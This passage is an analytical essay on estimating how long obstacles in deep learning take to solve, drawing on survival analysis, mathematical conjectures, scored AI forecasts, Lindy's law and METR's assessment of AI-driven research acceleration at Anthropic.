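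Related cases also make the sample look larger than it is, because five related rows contain less information than five unrelated ones. Clark and colleagues note that the Kaplan–Meier method treats events as independent. Here, a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended two of the rows in February 2024. The long-input cases also share methods, companies and chips, so if the first had taken ten years longer, the others would have been late as well.

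Merging or splitting cases changes the result even when the facts stay the same. Splitting vanishing gradients into three obstacles shortened the half-life by a year, and reducing the data cases and the long-input cases to one each lengthened it by almost four years.

Censoring also has to be uninformative. In a medical trial, this means that patients who drop out should have the same prospects as those who stay. The calculation goes wrong if people leave because the drug is making them ill. A bypass breaks this rule when the question is how long a true solution takes. Once reinforcement learning had reduced the need for new text, companies had less reason to solve the original shortage, so the remaining wait for a solution is probably longer than for an obstacle without a bypass, and the 10.2-year half-life for that version of the list is probably too low.

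### Larger samples with other gaps

A larger and more systematic sample exists for benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 language-model benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top five models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level that seems reachable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test answers private made little difference.

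This is a snapshot, so it doesn't show when each benchmark became saturated. A four-year-old saturated benchmark could have taken six months or nearly four years to saturate. Statisticians call this left-censoring. Because every case in the list is censored on one side or the other, the list can support only a rough estimate. The sample also favours benchmarks that lasted, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. Akhtar and colleagues point out that top models can bunch together at a low score, which means they have stalled without solving the task.

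*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) applies survival analysis to the time it took to reproduce published machine learning results by writing new code from scratch. Of 255 papers, 162 were reproduced, and dates were available for 90 of those. The average time was 219 days but the median was 54, because a few papers took years. The failures count as right-censored, since more effort might have succeeded.

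Nobody had recorded how long the failed attempts lasted, so Raff assigned each one the average time of the successes. Using the median instead gave much the same results. All the attempts were by one person, and Raff warns against treating the findings as definitive. A reconstruction of the whole field's obstacles since 1989 will have more gaps than one person's records over eight years.

### The mathematical conjectures

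The closest study of how long open problems last is about mathematics. In 2014 AI Impacts collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the year each was proposed and the year it was settled, if it had been. The group updated the list in 2020 and estimated the survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier method. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that a constant rate of resolution fits the curve closely, with a half-life of 117 years. That is 14 times the half-life for the deep learning cases.

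Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Very recent solutions may also be easier to remember, and the hardest conjectures may be the most notable. The far end of the curve is based on few cases, as it is for deep learning. The fit also leaves out the final point because no conjecture was still open at 750 years and the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero.

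An earlier study, Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), got a different answer from the same kind of list. They found exact dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 open. Their best estimate was a rate of 1% a year, which implies a half-life of about 69 years. They were responding to a *New Scientist* article that gave even odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, a question about the limits of fast computation, by 2024. That article had based its estimate on 18 solved problems and no open ones.

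Hisano and Sornette also found a way to detect missing cases. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. With that growth, a large share of the open conjectures should be young. The list had too few young ones, so it probably left out many conjectures that hadn't had time to become famous. The fit improved when they dropped conjectures under 20 years old.

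The deep learning table does badly on the same check. The field has grown much faster than 2% a year, so most of its open obstacles should be recent. Only one of the four open obstacles in the table is less than seven years old, which suggests that the table leaves out many recent obstacles that are still open.

Their own forecast for P versus NP was a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, which is what a rate of 1% a year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open when they wrote in 2012. Under a constant rate, the time already passed doesn't change the chance of a solution in the years ahead, so the remaining 12 years gave only about an 11% chance, before allowing for the growing number of mathematicians. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI obstacle. If the half-life is eight years, an obstacle that is still unsolved after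 seven years has a 50% chance of being solved in the next eight, the same as a new one.

### From conjectures to AI

AI Impacts offered its result as a starting point for estimating how long AI problems take, to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics. Davidson took up the suggestion in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted a rough annual chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person) before considering how the technology works. A half-life of 117 years implies a chance of about 1 in 170 a year.

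Davidson thought the conjectures had the best data of the report's four reference classes but were the least informative, because proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AI. The class that seemed most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Its data were much weaker, with 11 successful examples that took a median of 75 years to complete. Davidson ended up with a probability of about 1 in 300 a year. Forecasters often have to choose between a class with good data and one that resembles the problem.

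The mathematical rate is probably far too slow for obstacles inside deep learning. A mathematician who proves something slightly weaker than a conjecture leaves it open, but engineers can accept a partial fix or find a way around the problem, as they did with the shortages of labels and text. AI models have since exceeded that rate in mathematics too. In 2026 they settled the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) reports had resisted proof and disproof until then.

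Money and faster chips helped with several of the obstacles in deep learning, but they have helped less in mathematics. A conjecture may go decades with only a few people working on it seriously, and pure mathematicians have had less to gain from waiting for better equipment, at least until recently.

Engineering solutions can be less permanent than correct proofs. New optimizers, for example, have made training unstable again after older fixes had controlled the instability. The survival calculation treats solved obstacles as permanently solved, so it doesn't account for those that return.

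The conjectures may still be a fair guide to how long theoretical questions in deep learning, such as why loss spikes happen, take to answer. Those questions can stay open long after engineers have stopped needing the answers.

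## What made past estimates reliable or unreliable

A half-life range of 7 to 12 years is too vague for most purposes, so forecasters usually study the particular problem and predict a date or a score. Many of these forecasts can now be checked. Predictions of test scores have mostly been too low, while some famous predictions that machines would take over a whole job gave dates that were years too early.

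### Scores that rose faster than expected

Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed a forecasting contest he commissioned in 2021. Paid forecasters predicted the best score on several benchmarks for each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range they thought 90% likely.

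The miss on MATH was partly an accident of timing. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025, about three years after Minerva achieved it.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023 by listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimating what each might add. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH. The real gain was 18, and the final score of 69.6% was near the middle of his range. The paid forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already worked out that combining two published methods should give about 74%. He did well on both benchmarks, but two results can't establish that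 his method is better.

Skilled forecasters made the same kind of mistake in a larger tournament in 2022. It had 169 participants, some of them experts in the subject and others superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. By 2025, four of its AI questions had answers: the scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and the date of the first gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups expected machines to capture at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 0.01 million, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

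AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 showed no such clear bias, at least at first. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gave them a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Moving all the dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. The dates were therefore about right on average, but the forecasts were only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

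Levermore counted only public results and finished two weeks before GPT-4 came out. Forecast accuracy also varied by milestone. The table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows that AI won at poker in 2019, as forecast, but could explain its moves in a computer game in 2022, four years earlier than forecast.

The surveys are much less useful for distant dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey only a year earlier. For every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date was 2116. Wording made a large difference even within the first question. People who named a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities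 for fixed years put them 34 years away. Some of the forecast dates have already proved far too late. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but in 2026, as Patel recounts, it solved one in 88 hours.

The forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

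| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected it later. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were less accurate than most forecasts of scores. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

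In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, gave five tasks an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20% chance. When Cotra checked the predictions in August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that summer's mathematical olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had also done one of the harder ones, at least in spirit, by proving new theorems good enough for a leading journal. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's own review, concludes that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected. But there was still no public example of an AI organising a child's birthday party or a wedding from start to finish.

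### Promises that came due too soon

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Eight years later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that it hadn't replaced a single radiologist. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. A forecast about one skill can be roughly right and still be wrong about what will happen to the job. Hinton's forecast was about reading scans, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the report.

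Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Tesla began carrying a small group of invited passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

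A good demonstration of a self-driving car can be misleading. Suppose a prototype needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles, and the public would accept once every million. Passengers on a ten-mile test ride would almost never see a failure, but the car would have to become 1,000 times more reliable. That takes about ten doublings, or ten years if reliability doubles every year. Sohl-Dickstein (2025), in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, says that Waymo's cars drive well even in unfamiliar places, but that the company still spends a long time preparing for each city because it wants to eliminate very rare errors.

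Forecasts of scores can also be too high. In the 2021 contest, forecasters expected robust accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images to reach 70.4% by June 2022. It reached 66.6%, and the record didn't pass 70.4% until 2023. That miss was much smaller than the one on MATH, but it matters because the robustness benchmark was the only one of the four that measured a well-known open obstacle.

### Real limits and what people concluded from them

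Marcus and a group led by the MIT researcher Neil Thompson each identified real limits but overestimated how much those limits would hold AI back.

Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". His complaints included models' invented facts, stupid errors and lack of real understanding, and the hope that larger models would fix these problems. Two years later he reviewed about 20 claims from the article and found none of them wrong. Few had a date or score, so they would have been hard to prove wrong. For example, he marked the claim that AI is a field full of hype as "still true".

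Some of Marcus's marks were also generous. He wrote in 2024 that driverless cars had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already charging passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. He also repeated that deep learning was at its best when rough results were good enough and little was at stake. But by August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. Marcus could fairly reply that a proof checker is the kind of symbolic tool he had recommended adding to neural networks. However, Sohl-Dickstein points out that the models that won olympiad gold in 2025 worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

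Other items on the list have held up. Hallucination, for instance, was still an obstacle in late 2025. Marcus's wider claim, that scale alone wouldn't be enough, is hard to test because companies also added reinforcement learning, web search and tools that run code. His article identified obstacles fairly well but forecast progress poorly, because it left out how much developers could achieve while those obstacles remained.

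Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that training compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance. They started from a statistical rule that error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as much data. The networks they studied also needed proportionally more weights as the data grew. Training compute depends on weights times data, so halving the error takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times as much compute.

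Real networks needed much more computation. From published ImageNet results, they estimated that computation rose with the ninth power of the factor by which the error fell, so halving the error would take 2⁹, or 512, times as much. A rougher measure based on the hardware used gave about the fourteenth power, or some 16,000 times as much. They estimated that reducing the error to 5% would take another 100,000 times as much computation, even on their more optimistic model. They concluded that the cost would soon become prohibitive unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

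The narrow prediction held up for at least two years, since the best networks of 2022 still misclassified about 9% of ImageNet images. The wider warning was less accurate. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, and the compute used to train language models has grown about fourfold a year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 8.6 a year, or 100,000 in a little over five years. Nobody used all of this compute on ImageNet, but the amount that seemed prohibitive in 2020 was within reach of the largest companies by about 2025. Thompson and colleagues had the cost roughly right but greatly underestimated how much companies would be willing to spend.

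In the 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal said that the compute used in the largest experiments had been growing 11.5-fold a year. The biggest experiment of 2018 had cost about $10 million, so keeping up that pace through spending alone would have meant an experiment costing almost $200 billion by 2022, about 1% of the American economy. Bergal expected compute growth to slow, which it did, but was rightly unsure whether this would slow progress.

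### A score with a trend behind it

The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, and the forecasters had to predict a numerical score only a year ahead, with its recent history available. The 2022 tournament gives broader support for relying on trends. On the 38 questions with answers by 2025, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend, and even the group median didn't clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors the formula. It would have done badly on MATH, where the best score had hardly risen before Minerva.

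Models have also tended to master newer benchmarks faster than older ones, as Douwe Kiela and colleagues had noticed by 2021. Sohl-Dickstein says that on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts with doctorates, models went from roughly random guessing in 2023 to clearly beating doctoral students about two and a half years later. Other researchers announced better-than-human scores on parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests he helped organise, before he and his fellow organisers had published their paper on it.

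Scores on two newer benchmarks rose even faster. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, the best score went from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, scores went from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 100, so forecasters often use odds instead. A score of 2.5% is odds of 1 to 39, and 41.3% is about 0.7 to 1, so the odds rose roughly 27-fold in a year. Another 27-fold rise would bring them to 19 to 1, a score of 95%, by the end of 2027. But the same factor would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath's Tier 4, where the odds rose more than 700-fold in 14 months. From a starting score of 5%, a 27-fold rise would have given only about 59%.

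Progress on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was slower than some forecasters expected. They predicted that scores would follow the usual S-shaped curve and rise quickly towards the ceiling, but the odds of solving a problem rose only 1.7-fold in 2025. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Progress on robust accuracy also slowed sharply after the first two years. A trend can help predict the next year's progress without showing that the obstacle will soon be solved.

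There is fairly good evidence that trends help with forecasts of about a year, since forecasters have tested them on dozens of questions. The evidence is much weaker for forecasts of how long an obstacle will take to solve, because a benchmark is only a proxy for the obstacle. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark for AI to pass. In a later conversation, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that this was correct. A forecaster who used olympiad gold as a proxy for general ability could have predicted its date exactly and still wrongly concluded that AI could then do anything a person can.

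### A small version that already works

Once a method works on a small scale, forecasters can extrapolate from it, and the remaining wait is sometimes short. Attention went from an experimental translation network to Google Translate in two years. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes an experiment in which Karpathy had an AI agent look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model he had already tuned heavily. The agent found about 20 improvements that also worked on larger models, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The larger models were still tiny by 2026 standards, so this is evidence only about modest increases in size.

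Other small successes led to little for a long time. John Loud invented a ballpoint pen in 1888, but practical ones didn't appear until the 1930s, according to Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* In deep learning, the more efficient forms of attention from around 2020 worked in their inventors' tests but gained almost nothing in Google's comparison. The idea behind long short-term memory took 18 years to reach very deep image networks.

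Nobody seems to have counted how many methods that work in small models go on to work at frontier scale. Successful methods are easy to trace back to a small experiment, because almost every method starts as one. The failures are mostly papers that nobody followed up. A working demonstration shows that a method can work, so it should raise a forecaster's confidence somewhat, but the cases here can't show by how much.

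### Waiting for hardware or for an idea

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. It worked, but deep learning didn't take over image recognition until 23 years later. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network to find out what had been missing.

The original had about 10,000 weights and trained on 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation of the time and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. His copy got 4.1% of the test digits wrong. Using the same data, he then added techniques developed over the following 33 years, including rectified linear units, a better optimizer and slight random shifts of the training images. The error fell by about 60%, to 1.6%. The original's basic design and training method were already recognisably modern. Karpathy credits the 2012 advance mostly to the people who made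 chips faster, storage larger and labelled pictures easier to collect.

Chips improve fairly steadily, so waiting for hardware sounds easier to predict than waiting for an idea, but nobody knew how much computing power would be enough. Training LeCun's network took three days in 1989 and 90 seconds 33 years later. That is a speed-up of about 27% a year, and somebody in 1989 could have projected something like it. But AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and its training pictures contained roughly 100,000 times as many numbers in total as LeCun's. Faster ordinary processors couldn't have closed that gap by 2012. Thompson and colleagues recount that deep learning was still too slow for large applications in 2009, and that moving it to graphics chips made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Computer-game players had paid for most of the development of those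 chips, which no forecast based on neural networks would have included.

Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks, warned in 1960 that larger ones would soon overburden a conventional computer. He was right that computing power was missing, but it still took half a century for enough of it to arrive. Knowing that a problem needs better hardware is therefore useful only with an estimate of how much computing power it needs.

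The transformer is the usual example of an idea that could have come sooner. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks someone could have invented it in 2015, two years earlier, according to Patel, who has discussed Douglas's unfinished essay on the subject with him. Many researchers had already recognised that attention could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to parallelise. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the transformer in logical steps from the simplest language models.

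The dates of the transformer's components give some support to Douglas. Beren (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, argues that combining attention with residual connections made it much easier to build larger models. Attention dates from September 2014, but residual networks appeared only in December 2015, and layer normalization, which the original transformer also used, in July 2016. Counting from layer normalization, the transformer was less than a year late. Inventing it in mid-2015 would have required substitutes, such as highway networks and batch normalization, both brand new at the time.

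A wait of one or two years for an idea seems short, but it may be typical when many people are looking. Construction Physics used an AI model to estimate how much earlier someone could have built a working example of each of 190 major inventions, and most of the gaps were not very long. One exception was the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Physicists had known its principle for more than 30 years before Charles Townes combined it with a technique familiar to engineers, and few people at the time knew both fields well.

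These are weak grounds for a forecast, though, because they all start from a successful invention, whose parts are easy to list in hindsight. In 2015 nobody could have been sure that attention and residual connections were the right ideas to combine. For an obstacle such as continual learning, forecasters can't tell whether all the parts already exist, so they can't tell whether the wait for someone to combine them has started.

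The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. Dubach argues that the transformer won because it ran well in parallel on graphics chips, not because attention was a better theory. If so, its success depended on the hardware as well as the idea. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. The researchers thought the falling cost of computation had mattered most, but that data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort had also contributed substantially.

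### Trials that are cheap to repeat

Models learned to program long before they could reliably use a website, even though checking whether an AI has booked the right flight is about as easy as checking whether a program runs. This puzzled Dwarkesh Patel. His explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can practise it at once, as they can with coding. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

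Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 200 tries. A thousand parallel attempts will produce about five successes to learn from, but someone who can run only 20 has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one. If the task involves a website that changes between attempts, it is also hard to tell which action led to a success.

Developers can build copies of common websites and office programs for agents to practise on. Patel says this was still slow manual work, but expects computer use to improve a great deal once AI can build the copies itself. The scores on OSWorld fit this explanation. Its tasks run on virtual computers that developers can reset repeatedly, and models improved faster there in 2025 than the forecasters expected. Cotra's results fit too, since AI improved quickly in mathematics but nobody had seen it organise a wedding. Patel also mentions other reasons for slow progress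 on computer use, such as a shortage of good visual data and the space that video takes up in a context window. The comparison between programming and websites can't separate these causes.

Repeating attempts helps only if some of them succeed, or at least come closer than others. Several obstacles in earlier sections lasted for years even though attempts were easy to repeat. Montezuma's Revenge is easy to restart, but it went unsolved for more than three years because agents so rarely got any reward. Anyone with a few graphics chips can test a defence against altered images thousands of times, but that problem has remained unsolved for over a decade.

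Obstacles that require expensive trials don't always take long to solve either. Loss spikes in the largest runs were expensive to study, but after about three years one team had trained a very large model without any. Results on the Remote Labor Index count more directly against Patel's argument. Its freelance projects take skilled people many hours, and human judges decide whether the work is good enough, yet the best score rose steeply in about a year. Models may have learned the necessary skills on tasks that are easier to repeat, which would mean that practice carries over further than Patel feared. He says it is an open question how far practice carries over to skills that nobody can rehearse.

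## Whether past durations apply to today's obstacles

People did nearly all the research behind the 14 cases in the survival table. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at some leading companies, so today's obstacles may be solved faster than those were. Some forecasters expect short waits even without this change, because big advances in AI have come fairly often. Others still think a decade or more is a sensible guess.

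### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms addresses readers who believe that language models can never become human-level AI and conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, meaning an advance as large as the transformer or even deep learning itself. The time since the last such advance then gives a rough estimate of the wait for the next one. Once somebody finds it, he argues, scaling it up should be quick because the companies already have the chips, so the whole delay could be only a few years.

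The estimate of the wait comes from Lindy's law. Suppose a forecaster looks at the field at a random moment between two breakthroughs, a years after the first. The moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. The next breakthrough is more than t years away only if the forecaster has arrived in the first a/(a + t) of the gap, and the chance of that is a/(a + t). So

chance of a breakthrough within t more years = t/(a + t)

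The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine (9/18). The chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16.

The chance of a breakthrough in any given year falls as the wait goes on. Nine years after the transformer, the chance for the next year is 10%, but after nine more years without a breakthrough it would be about 5%. A forecaster would have to allow 81 years to be 90% sure of seeing one. Alexander cares more about the near term. He puts the chance of a breakthrough within three to five years at 25%, and that is about as soon as many people expect human-level AI from language models alone.

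### Choosing the milestone

The rule is simple, but the answer depends almost entirely on which past advance the forecaster counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks supports all of these estimates:

| Last advance as large as the one needed | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1 year 4 months | 4 years |
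| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander uses 2017 and 2010 because well-known sceptics think the field went wrong with language models. Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI could come from another kind of deep learning, and Gary Marcus thinks it could come from deep learning combined with something else. Using those dates is a fair way to answer LeCun and Marcus, but it is a weaker basis for a general forecast because nobody knows how large the missing advance is.

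The rule would also have done badly on Alexander's own list. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given about a 2% chance of a comparable advance in the next year, just before deep learning took off. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 50% chance within a year, but the next landmark on the list came four years later. Forecasters also tend to ask about the next breakthrough when there has just been one or when progress seems to have stopped, rather than at random moments.

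A new paradigm may also leave a particular obstacle unsolved. Reasoning models eased the text shortage in 2024 but did not reduce catastrophic forgetting. An estimate for one obstacle should therefore count from when that obstacle was first described, which for forgetting was 1989. This gives forgetting a 50% chance of lasting another 37 years. Counting instead from Patel's June 2025 complaint that models don't learn on the job gives a 50% chance of a solution within a year and a half.

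Lindy's law also looks too optimistic for the obstacles in the survival table. Under the law, an open obstacle has an even chance of being solved before its age doubles. On the survival curve, researchers solved only about 29% of the obstacles still open at year 2 by year 4, about 29% of those open at year 4 by year 8, and about 25% of those open at year 8 by year 16. These figures come from very few cases, but they suggest longer waits than the law predicts, whereas Alexander calls the law an upper bound on the wait.

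Alexander calls it an upper bound because the field keeps growing. New ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but a growing field also adds people, and the two effects roughly cancel. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will add to their number. Similarly, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each improvement takes more work than the last, and that companies kept up the old pace only by hiring more people and buying more compute. The past rate therefore already reflects rapid growth. If that growth stopped, new obstacles would take longer to solve than the past rate suggests.

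The claim about scaling up is plausible, but it should allow for some delay. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that time to building up compute that now exists. A company that finds a new paradigm in 2030 could give it a huge training run almost at once, if it were willing to take the risk. But the method might not work at that size. In Moonshot's test models, for example, attention scores were harmless at 16 billion weights but grew uncontrollably at 53 billion. If it takes two years to get a new paradigm working at full scale, the chance of having it in use within three years falls from 25% to 10%, because somebody would have to find it in the first year.

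Alexander also argues that companies already have alternatives to scaling and will try them as soon as scaling stops working. They may, but the alternatives could fail too. Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and most failed under proper testing. Alexander's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks "needs a new paradigm" means "decades away", but it can't be used to date a solution to continual learning or any other specific problem.

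### A decade, or until 2040

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy estimated that agents good enough to work like an employee were a decade away. The problems he listed included limited intelligence, weak handling of images and other media, poor use of computers, and the lack of continual learning. He had also led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving cars, where going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Someone with that experience will naturally expect a long gap between a good demonstration and an agent that can work without supervision.

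A decade is not a pessimistic estimate by the historical rate. If the four problems are independent and each has the 8.2-year half-life calculated from the 14 cases, each has a 57% chance of being solved within ten years, and the chance that all four are solved is 0.57⁴, or about 11%. An even chance of solving all four in ten years would require a half-life of 3.8 years. The problems surely overlap, which raises the chance of solving them all, and computer use has improved a lot since Karpathy spoke. But expecting all four to be solved in two or three years assumes a much faster rate than the one in the table.

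Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives the most developed argument for a long wait. In April 2025, Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job around 2045. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

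Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Such an explosion would require the gains from each improvement to help produce the next, through many factors of ten, before the process faded. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated in 2027 or a year or two later, and thinks problems such as models' need for so much data would then "melt away relatively quickly".

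Erdil's two numbers describe slightly different events, but together they imply a higher yearly chance before 2028 than after. A 20% chance in about two years is roughly 10% a year. If that rate continued, the median would be 2033. For the median to be 2040, the chance has to fall to about 4% a year after 2028. So Erdil mostly expects either that AI research will take off soon or that the old obstacles will last for years, rather than slow, steady progress.

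### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether research has sped up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data, which included scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team.

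METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the rest of the evidence, METR estimated that progress had become "around twice" as fast, and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

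METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models may be one of those other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the work.

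METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the same data in other ways. The figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other companies could be misleading instead.

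Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which would help in forecasting how long an obstacle will last. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

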